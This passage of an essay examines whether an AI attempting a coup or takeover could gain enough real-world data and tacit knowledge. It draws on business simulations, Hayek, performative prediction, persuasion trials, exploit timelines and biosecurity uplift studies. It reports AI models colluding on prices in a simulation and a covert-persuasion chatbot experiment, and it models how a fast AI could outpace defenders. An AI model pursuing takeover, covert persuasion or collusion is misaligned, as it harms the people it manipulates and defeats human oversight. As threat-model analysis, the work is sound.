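The tasks in Vending-Bench 2 include none of these problems, which depended on customers who could talk to the shopkeeper, had ideas of their own and enjoyed causing trouble. Reporters caused more trouble when Anthropic lent the shop to the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom. According to Futurism, the AI started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. A few months later, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, beat its rivals in the simulation.

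The comparison between the shop and the simulation is imperfect because the models, goods and customers all differed. Anthropic's employees and the reporters were also trying to break the shop, so they were harder customers than most businesses have, but someone attempting a takeover would face people who tried even harder. Anthropic blames many of the failures on training the models to be helpful, which made them act more like friends than traders. The same training may explain why simulated customers are too polite.

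In April 2026 Andon Labs went further and opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the shop's AI manager, Luna, had $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. Luna decided what to stock, set the prices and hired the staff, while human attendants stacked the shelves and greeted customers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Luna made mistakes with employees' schedules and placed large orders the shop didn't need. One of the founders said Luna could do each task individually but might lack some strategic element needed to make money. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Andon Labs was also running cafés, where a lead agent had advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers.

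The real shops have also improved the simulation. Vending-Bench 2 includes dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, which the first version didn't. In another test, models ran competing machines and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began to coordinate their prices, until GPT-5.6 Sol started selling below the minimum price it had suggested. Claude Opus 5 finished with the most money, $11,182 on average. This is a harder test of business sense, but the competitors are AI models, which may share habits that human shopkeepers lack.

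### What only a market can reveal

Reed argues that some simulations would fail even if a superintelligent system built them. Whether a product is good depends on what millions of people choose when they see it next to its alternatives and have to pay for it. Reed says this information doesn't exist until people make those choices, so a simulator has nothing to copy.

The argument comes from a debate about planned economies. Reed credits it to the economist Friedrich Hayek, while noting that Ludwig von Mises made the point earlier. In 1920 Mises argued that a state that owned all the factories and machines would have no market prices for them, and so couldn't work out which ways of producing things were worth the cost. Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* explained that prices sum up facts scattered among thousands of people, which no planner could collect in time. If a tin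 mine closes, for example, tin becomes more expensive and buyers use less of it, although most of them never learn why. In a later lecture, Hayek described competition as a way of discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know.

Hayek's two points have different consequences for AI. Scattered knowledge exists, so a system with access to enough emails, sales records and conversations could gather some of it. Choices that people haven't made yet are a harder problem, because even they may not know what they would do. Reed relies mainly on the second point.

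Reed illustrates the point with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. Before each game Reed spends weeks planning every round, and within five minutes the plan is useless. Reed expects a system that had improved itself in isolation to fare much the same once it had to deal with the real world. The example doesn't prove much. Reed admits to being bad at the game, and the opponents' choices are hard to foresee mainly because each player is trying to upset the others' plans.

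The argument also applies to people. No founder has data on how customers will respond to a product that doesn't exist yet, but about one in five first-time founders in the venture capital study succeeded anyway. They could because much of what customers want can be predicted before a new market exists. A shopkeeper knows that cold drinks will sell in July. So Reed gives a good reason to think that an AI system would have to test its ideas on real people, but not that it would have to do so on a large scale. Hayek and Mises were writing about planning a whole economy, which requires vastly more knowledge than a single business or plot does.

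A coup does have something like Reed's missing data. Whether a regiment will obey an illegal order may depend on what each soldier thinks the others will do, and the soldiers may not decide until the order comes. A simulator can't copy a decision that hasn't been made yet, though it can estimate the odds. Human plotters face the same uncertainty.

### Rough simulators and a little real data

An AI system can often choose the best of a few plans without knowing exactly what will happen. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives a condition for when a rough simulator is good enough. If the simulator's estimate of each plan's value is off by at most e, the system will pick the best plan whenever that plan is better than the others by more than 2e. Suppose one plan has a 60 per cent chance of success and another has 30 per cent. A simulator that is wrong by up to 10 percentage points will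 estimate the first at 50 per cent or more and the second at 40 per cent or less, so the system will choose the first. If the plans differ by 20 points or less, the system may choose the worse one, but this lowers its chance of success by at most 20 points.

The length of the task still matters. If only the final outcome counts and each step has an error of 1 per cent, e is at most about 10 points for a task with ten steps, but it could be as high as 63 points for one with 100 steps, which makes the guarantee useless. The condition also doesn't ensure that any of the plans is good, since a simulator may correctly rank five plots that would all fail.

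Real data can correct a simulator's mistakes, as the real shops did for Vending-Bench. *RealUserSim* used more than 14,000 conversations between people and chatbots to build 7,275 profiles of how individuals behave, then had models imitate those profiles. Without such data, the models matched real people's style only 6 to 8 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues recommend a cheaper way to test AI agents, in which simulators run most of the tests and people repeat a small sample of the tasks.

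The sample of real conversations can be quite small if the simulator is consistently wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the easiest simulated customers raised the agent's success rate by 14 percentage points. About 45 conversations with real people would bring the margin of error down to that size and would usually reveal such a large bias. But *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) warns that high accuracy scores for digital twins don't establish how much real measurement the twins can save.

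This kind of correction works best for averages. Someone who sends a million messages can do well with a simulator that predicts what share of people will respond, even if it can't predict which ones, and can learn from the first few thousand replies. But a plot may depend on one general, and a simulator that is right about most generals could still be wrong about that one. The plotters would also have trouble collecting even 45 real conversations with army officers, since any officer could end the plot by reporting the conversation.

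## When people adapt and old data go stale

Conversations with real people can correct a simulator only while people keep behaving as they did in those conversations. Suppose a bank trains a program on past card fraud. Thieves notice which purchases the program blocks and switch to others. The old records are still accurate, but they describe tricks that thieves no longer use. Useful data for a task that involves people can therefore be scarce even when there are many records.

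But people and institutions can be slow to adapt, and many copies of an AI system can collect new data quickly. So even a system that learns little from each example might keep up with the changes people make.

### Rules that people learn to beat

Economists ran into this problem in the 1970s. In earlier data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could raise employment by allowing a little more inflation. But workers and companies came to expect the inflation and built it into wages and prices, and many countries ended up with both high inflation and high unemployment. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that such patterns are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because they depend on what people expected under the old one. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, is a reason to study what people want and know, since those change less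 than their behaviour does.

Moritz Hardt and colleagues described a similar problem as a game in *Strategic Classification* (2015). One player, the Jury, chooses a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The other, the Contestant, then spends effort or money to change what the Jury sees and be accepted.

For example, a bank might want to lend only to people whose honest credit score is at least 600. Applicants can raise their score by a point for $10 without becoming any more reliable, and the loan is worth $305 to them. If the bank sets the bar at 600, everyone with an honest score from 570 to 599 will pay to reach it. If it sets the bar at 630, someone at 600 will pay $300 to reach it, but someone at 599 won't pay $310. The bank then lends to exactly the people it wanted, although some of them have to waste money raising their scores.

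The bank could work this out just from what cheating costs and what the loan is worth, without records of past cheating. A system that understands people's motives can therefore sometimes prepare for a response it has never seen. Real cases are harder, because costs differ from person to person and the system may not know them. *Strategic Classification* also proves that, for some kinds of cost, no fast method can reliably find even a nearly perfect rule, unless a famous conjecture in computer science is wrong. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is also hard to find a rule that no small change would improve. But these results are about the worst cases, and an attacker rarely needs the best possible rule.

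### When retraining settles down

The usual response to stale data is to collect new data and retrain. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when this succeeds. They call a prediction performative if it changes the thing it predicts, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers to a different road.

A model is performatively stable if it's the best model for the data that appear once people respond to it. In symbols, a model θ* is stable if

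θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ*)

Here D(θ*) is the range of cases that arise when the model θ* is in use, Z is one of those cases, and ℓ is the model's error on it. Retraining a stable model produces the same model, so its data no longer go stale.

Suppose an app forecasts the share of drivers who will take a bridge, and each new forecast is the share that took it last time. Some drivers want to avoid a queue, so when the app forecasts a share f, the real share is 0.8 − 0.5f. A forecast of 80 per cent leads to a real share of 40 per cent, which becomes the next forecast and leads to 60 per cent, and so on. Now suppose instead that every driver avoids the bridge if the forecast is 50 per cent or more, and takes it otherwise.

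| Forecast number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drivers respond mildly | 80% | 40% | 60% | 50% | 55% | 52.5% |
| Drivers all respond together | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The first row settles at 53.3 per cent, where the forecast and the real share are equal. The second row, which follows an example by Perdomo and colleagues, never settles, because no forecast comes true.

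They proved that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

where ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, and γ and β describe the shape of the error function. For a single forecast judged by its squared error, γ/β is 1. Retraining then settles if a ten-point change in the forecast moves the real share by less than ten points. In the mild case it moves by five, so each round halves the distance to the stable forecast.

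Adaptation alone therefore doesn't make data useless. A few rounds of retraining are enough if people respond mildly, and retraining more slowly can help if they respond sharply. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this slower method. An app that moved its forecast only a tenth of the way towards the latest result would end up alternating between about 47 and 53 per cent. Its forecast would still be off by about 50 percentage points each time, rather than 100.

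A stable model can also be a bad one, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the worst model available. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that expects a customer to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Similarly, an AI system that treated a wavering official as an enemy could turn that person into one, and what it observed afterwards would confirm its forecast.

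Each round of retraining also takes fresh data, because the earlier data come from people who were responding to a different model. Under Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee, halving the permitted error can multiply the cases needed per round by 2^m, where m is how many numbers describe each case. With ten numbers, that is a factor of 1,024. Most real problems need far fewer cases than the guarantee calls for, but a system that has to be retrained each time people adapt to it still needs a steady supply of new ones.

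Malware detectors show how much value old data can lose. In 2019 Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues re-examined detectors for Android phones, using 129,000 apps from a three-year period. Some detectors had published scores of up to 0.99 out of 1, partly because they had been trained on apps newer than the ones they were tested on. When trained only on older apps, they did much worse, and their performance declined as the test apps became newer. Retraining every month recovered much of the loss, but somebody first had to label the new apps as safe or harmful. Not all of the decline came from attackers adapting, because ordinary apps also change over the years.

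### Whether AI can out-argue people

An AI system would seem to need up-to-date data about its audience to be persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well current models persuade people without such data. In their first three experiments, volunteers rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with either an AI model or a person, without knowing which, and then rated the proposal again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further AI moved it.

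| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In a fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

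AI's advantage came mainly from the amount it could write. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and true claims were no better a predictor than false ones. Text about public policy is abundant, so AI companies already had plenty of data for the skill that won these contests.

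The contests provide less evidence about whether AI adapts well to a particular listener. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a live conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a single message from the same model. But the message was 200 words long, while the conversations averaged seven turns, so some of the extra effect may have come from additional arguments rather than from the model's response to what the person said.

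The human experts were slow to learn from the AI that had beaten them. Forty-three debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and compare its replies with their own. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims in each conversation, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

### Covert persuasion

A chatbot can persuade people only if the persuasive conversation takes place. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users had an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some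 of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that included zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. A more sensitive measure, which combined three questions, did detect a covert effect, but it was about a tenth the size of the open one.

The main obstacle was a lack of opportunities. After five weeks, only a third of users in the covert group had received a mention of the policy, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot. Even then, 40 per cent never saw it mentioned, and it appeared in only 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations. When it did appear, the relevant sentences had a median length of 54 words in total, compared with 212 in the open conversation. In another test, Velez and colleagues paid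 people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had secret instructions to praise it. This moved opinion about five times as much as the covert campaign, so hidden persuasion can work when people discuss the relevant topic.

The chatbot followed the same instructions throughout the experiment, and nobody retrained it on the arguments that had worked. A system that learned as it went might have done better, but hiding its influence from its audience would have made it much harder to learn which methods worked, because the covert effect was so small. Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. By a common rule of thumb, a simple comparison of two groups needs about 120 people in each to detect an effect as large as that of the open conversation, and about 14,000 in each to detect that of the covert conversation.

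Scale could solve part of this problem. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5 per cent of Americans' conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues quote. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would have about 50,000 on the subject. But its operator would not know how those people later voted, so it would still lack a reliable measure of success.

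### Whether people become resistant

Neither study tested whether someone who has met a persuasive AI many times becomes harder to persuade. In the covert experiment, weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew or shrank, but the effect was so small that a change would have been hard to detect. Users in the covert group were slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. If enough users left, the system would lose its audience and its source of data.

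Opinions also drifted back on their own. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed many of their volunteers again after five to ten months and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This looks more like forgetting than resistance, but a persuader who needs lasting support would probably still have to keep returning to the same people.

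The best evidence that people can learn to resist AI persuasion comes from Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Before a political conversation with an AI, they warned some of their 3,208 participants that such systems can have instructions to persuade and may present only one side. The warning cut the change in opinion by about 48 per cent. Also telling people which side the AI would take made no clear further difference, and the warning didn't noticeably reduce their trust in AI generally.

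If a warning also halved AI's effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' contests, AI would be about as persuasive there as a professional canvasser was when people got no warning. That would be a big improvement from a few sentences of text, which a government could show to millions of people. But about half of the effect remained in the experiments that tested the warning, even though participants read it just before the conversation. Those experiments didn't test whether it would still help a month later.

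### Attackers and defenders in October 2026

It is easier to see both sides adapting in software, because computers record when each attack and repair happened. In October 2026, developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The flaws could let a stranger take control of a server.

Some attackers and some defenders acted before the official patch was released. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, four days before the patch. The security company CrowdSec reports in *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) that it had a temporary block running for its customers 3 hours and 47 minutes before the patch, and that it had stopped requests from 17 addresses before the flaws were officially published.

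The attackers then made many attempts, with little success. By the morning of 26 October, one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The confirmed successes were on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately made easy to attack. A security firm had privately built an attack that worked reliably on ordinary servers, according to the firm's chief executive. The attackers had plenty of targets and lost little by failing, but they still lacked a method that someone on the defenders' side already had.

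Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the emergency had been real or the security industry had overreacted. The lack of a disaster in the first week doesn't settle this, because the quick response may have helped prevent one. Attackers also sometimes move faster. *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (UT Austin RSOC, 2026) reports that in July, attackers were using a flaw in the website software WordPress about 90 minutes after its makers released a fix.

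Many defenders are far slower than that. Cran (2026), in *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619*, estimated that about three in four PHP services that reveal their version were running one too old to receive the official fix. Services that reveal their version may be less carefully run than the rest, so the share among all PHP services could be lower. Still, an attacker who will accept any victim can look for the slowest defender, and last year's methods will often work there. An attacker who has to break into a particular well-run organisation can't switch to a slower one.

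### When speed makes up for slow learning

A learner keeps up with changing behaviour if it can collect enough new data before the behaviour changes again:

n < r × T

Here n is the number of observations a learner needs, r is the number it can make in a day, and T is the number of days before people change. Suppose a human negotiator needs 50 conversations to recognise a new pattern and has five a day, so learning it takes ten days. Suppose also that an AI system needs 5,000 conversations, a hundred times as many, but its copies together can hold 10,000 a day, so learning it takes half a day. If the pattern lasts a week, only the AI system will learn it in time, even though it is less sample-efficient.

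In this example the AI system makes observations 2,000 times as fast as the person, so it can be up to 2,000 times less efficient and still learn at least as quickly. If it were a million times less efficient, which is Patel's estimate for training a model's weights, it would need 50 million conversations and nearly 14 years. Speed is therefore much more useful to a system that can learn during use, from notes and reasoning, than to one that has to be retrained from raw examples.

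The formula assumes that people change after a certain time. Often they change because they have noticed something, and then working faster can simply make them notice sooner. If defenders become suspicious after k contacts and take d days to act on the suspicion, the system gets roughly

k + r × d

observations before the response. Suppose k is 20 and the system makes 10,000 observations a day. If the defenders act immediately, it gets 20, whether it collects them in a month or a minute. If they need three days for meetings and approvals, it gets 30,020. A fast system gains the most from an opponent that notices quickly but acts slowly, which is a fair description of many bureaucracies. The programs that beat KataGo at Go had an even easier opponent, since the copy they practised against never changed at all.

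Defenders can reduce d by preparing their response in advance, as CrowdSec did with its temporary block. They can also use AI themselves, in which case many fast copies would watch for new attacks while others made them.

The number of chances to collect data may also be small. An attacker on the Internet can find millions of servers, so a fast system can keep collecting data for a long time. But if only 200 officers command the troops around a capital, a system that needs 5,000 conversations can't get them by working faster.

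## Knowledge that is not written down

The 200 officers around a capital can have only a limited number of conversations with an AI system, but each of them already knows a lot about the others, such as who bears a grudge, whose orders people ignore and who panics under pressure. Hardly any of this is written down. Philosophers use the term tacit knowledge for know-how that people use but have not written down. If dangerous acts depend on it, an AI system that has read everything ever written could still lack the knowledge needed to carry them out.

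The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was cycling. A cyclist who begins to fall steers towards the fall, along a curve that depends on the speed. At twice the speed, the same lean requires a curve a quarter as tight. Most cyclists follow this rule without being able to state it, and learning it from a book doesn't stop a beginner from falling off.

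Harry Collins, a sociologist, found the same problem in physics. In the early 1970s he studied laboratories that were trying to copy a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. None of them got a laser to work from published articles alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, and some laboratories failed despite such contact. Part of the trouble was that the builders didn't always know which details mattered. For example, certain wires had to be short, and someone who copied a working laser could get this right without either side mentioning it.

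Collins later distinguished several reasons why knowledge stays unwritten. People may keep it secret or not realise that it matters, as with the wires. It may be a bodily skill, like balancing on a bicycle. Or it may belong to a whole society, like knowing when a joke would be rude, which people learn by living among others who know it. Collins thought that machines could in principle acquire secrets, overlooked details and bodily skills, but that nobody knew how to give them social knowledge. Language models have since learned a surprising amount of social knowledge from text.

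### Weapons programmes

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 article. Designers at the American weapons laboratories told them that the work depended on judgement, which newcomers took years to acquire from experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared how long countries took to build their first bomb. The United States took about three years. The Soviet Union took four, even with detailed information from spies about the American design, and Britain took five, even though some of its scientists had worked on the American project. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if all the designers retired without training successors, the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons, because a later generation would have the documents but would need to rediscover much of the skill.

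The interviews are better evidence than the dates, because Britain and the Soviet Union might have taken just as long with perfect instructions. Both had just come out of a ruinous war and had less money to spend, and the Soviet programme was also short of uranium.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) makes a similar case about biological weapons. It compares state programmes, including those of the Soviet Union, the United States, Iraq and South Africa, and finds that money, equipment and trained scientists often produced disappointing results. Ouagrham-Gormley attributes much of the difference in results to management. Skills spread when people worked side by side for years, and were lost when staff left or managers kept teams apart for secrecy. Even within the huge Soviet programme, a second site could not take over another's work from documents alone and needed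 help from experienced people. The measures that hide a secret project therefore also stop its members from learning from one another. Copies of an AI system could avoid some of this problem by sharing notes freely, but any human helpers would still face it.

Critics think this history makes the barrier look higher than it is. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory hired a few young physicists with no weapons experience and asked them to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. They took less than three years, and experts judged that the design would probably have worked. Nobody built the bomb, so the exercise tested only the design work.

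James Revill and Catherine Jefferson argued in 2014 that information technology had partly eroded tacit knowledge in biology, but they warned against ignoring what remained. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey went further in a 2025 paper for RAND, an American research institute. They argued that assessments of AI risk wrongly assume that people can't put the necessary skills into words, and pointed to cases in which people without formal training had completed difficult technical projects. Such cases show that some people can manage without a teacher, but not how many others tried and failed.

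Missing know-how may prevent the worst outcome and still leave a group able to do serious harm. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, is not known to have killed anyone with its biological weapons. The cult's work fell far short of a state programme's standards, but its chemical attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed 13 people.

### Novices in a laboratory

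A randomised trial can separate the effect of AI from everything else that differs between projects. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. It involved 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who had access to a well-equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had safety training but no teacher, and had to work out how to do five tasks that stood in for a procedure of concern to biosecurity experts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, as well as the Internet. The other 76 could use only the Internet.

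Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, having no effect, or raising the rate to more than two and a half times what it was without AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

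Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded in keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the others reached the step. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, which they chose after seeing the results, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

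The participants' experience fits the idea that physical skills are easier to show than to describe. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, and the AI group found AI less helpful in the eighth week than in the second. But people who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells, and the models also made factual mistakes, such as recommending the wrong materials. Better models could avoid those mistakes without any new way of teaching physical skills.

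Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the group without AI learned it from the Internet. This result counts against the sceptics and suggests that experts may be wrong about which of their skills are tacit, especially now that so many people film themselves at work.

AI makes a much bigger difference when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the Internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the Internet also attempted four of the sets of tasks, and the novices with AI did better than them on three. The models often scored higher alone than when a novice was using them. The two studies measured different things, so their ratios aren't directly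 comparable, but we would expect this contrast if AI supplied the written part of an expert's knowledge and little of the rest.

### Specialists and generalists

Anthropic's June 2026 safety report for Claude Mythos 5 describes a newer exercise that tested whether AI can replace a specialist's knowledge. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models. Three specialised in plant diseases, and two of those were world-leading experts on the disease in the exercise. The other three were general microbiologists. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease, and independent experts graded the plans.

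Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic considered this its strongest single piece of evidence that the model could substitute for scarce experts.

It is still weak evidence, because there were only six teams. If all six had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by luck one time in five. So the result fits the view that AI had removed the specialists' advantage, but it could also have happened if they still had a small one. No team worked without AI, so we don't know how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, where a specialist's unwritten knowledge might matter most.

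Other experts who tested the model noticed problems of this kind. They said it underestimated how failures build up over a long biological project, and that its instructions stayed superficial until an expert improved them. It was also more useful to people who already knew more. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not yet replace most kinds of world-class expertise, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

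### Knowledge inside an office

Office work requires no manual skill, and most of it is already done on computers, but Patel argued in a 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, that AI workers were failing at it because they don't learn on the job. Patel had spent about 100 hours building AI tools for podcast work such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated the results five out of ten. A model without continual learning stays at that level, while a human assistant might start no better but would learn what the audience likes, notice small mistakes and be much more useful six months later.

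METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, happened to test a case in which people had years of such experience and the AI had none. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they thought it had saved them 20 per cent of their time.

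Becker and colleagues thought unwritten knowledge was one of five likely causes of the slowdown. The programmers said that AI lacked important information about the project that wasn't in the code, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. The other likely causes included unreliable answers and too much faith in AI, so the trial doesn't show how much of the slowdown came from unwritten knowledge.

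METR (2026) then tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. The table compares the results.

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | 95 per cent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Those who returned, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

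Both later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to give up AI for half their work, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore left out many of the people and tasks that AI helped most.

METR's other measurements point the same way but are less reliable. In a May 2026 survey, people estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been, gave the lowest estimates. A METR analysis from February 2026 used a language model to estimate that seven colleagues' tasks would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. The analysis describes these figures as a loose upper limit.

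METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared two AI models by giving participants eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Everyone had the same task, and the result could be checked by timing the program, so long experience of a particular organisation would have helped little. Better models can evidently make up for some missing know-how, but this trial wasn't designed to measure how much.

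Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests work that needs even less inside knowledge. It uses 240 real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and data analysis, half of which took a professional more than 11.5 hours. The AI gets the client's instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. When the test came out, the best system succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the gain came from better tools and larger budgets. The original limit was $30 per project, while Fable 5 had $150 and a second AI agent to criticise its drafts.

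These failures don't fit Patel's explanation well. The test leaves out projects that involve dealing directly with the client, so the AI didn't fail because it had missed six months of meetings. When the test launched, 45.6 per cent of the failed projects were of poor quality and 35.7 per cent were incomplete. AI workers evidently have other problems besides not learning on the job. But knowing what a client will accept is also partly tacit, and machines are bad at that too. An automated judge accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3 per cent.

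Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work also involve unwritten standards. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models met 65 per cent of the requirements. Fable 5.1 had plenty of Epoch AI's charts to learn from, but it still produced a crowded one, while a human designer made a simple one. The test no longer included basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right at the first attempt and Epoch AI now partly automates them.

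Unwritten knowledge can also limit a company's output after AI has sped up its individual workers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI made programming more productive, but not all of the gain reached the firms' output. When programmers used AI agents, their colleagues took longer to review the code and asked for more corrections. Experienced reviewers are often the people who remember why an odd piece of code exists, so their time becomes scarcer as AI writes more code.

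### How AI systems could learn it

Much of the knowledge in a company is unwritten only because nobody has recorded it. Recordings of people's screens would capture the steps between a blank page and a finished report, which Reed says are missing from today's training data. Video can capture the steps of some manual work, though not how hard a hand is pressing. A robot laboratory requires a more complete record, because someone has to turn every movement into an instruction for it to work.

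Companies' emails and messages would reveal a lot about who relies on whom, but the public has seen very few of them. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, American regulators released about half a million emails from some 150 employees, and researchers were still using them two decades later because almost nothing similar was available. An AI system that works inside a company can read that company's messages every day. Those messages are still an incomplete record, since people often save the most delicate matters for a phone call.

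An AI system could also ask people what they know. In the discussion under Understanding AI's essay on superintelligence, one reader asked what would stop an AI from persuading people to help it. The reply was that it could, but not much faster than a human could, and that a company whose staff kept getting oddly specific questions from a stranger would soon tell them to stop answering. The reader countered that large organisations regularly fall for fraudulent emails. Both points are reasonable when the questions come from a stranger, but employees would expect questions from an AI system that their own company had installed. That system would still miss what people don't realise they know, as with the laser builders and their wires, unless it could also watch them work.

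The system then has to remember what it has learned. Someone who reads and hears 8,000 words each working day takes in about a million words in six months. Leading models can already read almost that much at once, so the harder task is to pick out what matters and apply it months later. Models kept poor notes while playing Epoch AI's board game in July, but their improvement since then suggests that this weakness may not last.

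### From one institution to many

Working in many firms at once helps only if the lessons carry over. Suppose a newcomer has to learn 100 things to run a purchasing department well, of which 70 are the same everywhere and 30 are peculiar to the firm. A system that has already worked elsewhere needs only the 30, but it can't get below 30 by working in a thousand more firms. If c is the share that firms have in common, experience elsewhere can reduce the learning by a factor of at most

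1/(1 − c)

The limit is about 3.3 when c is 70 per cent and 10 when c is 90 per cent. Nobody has measured c for AI systems.

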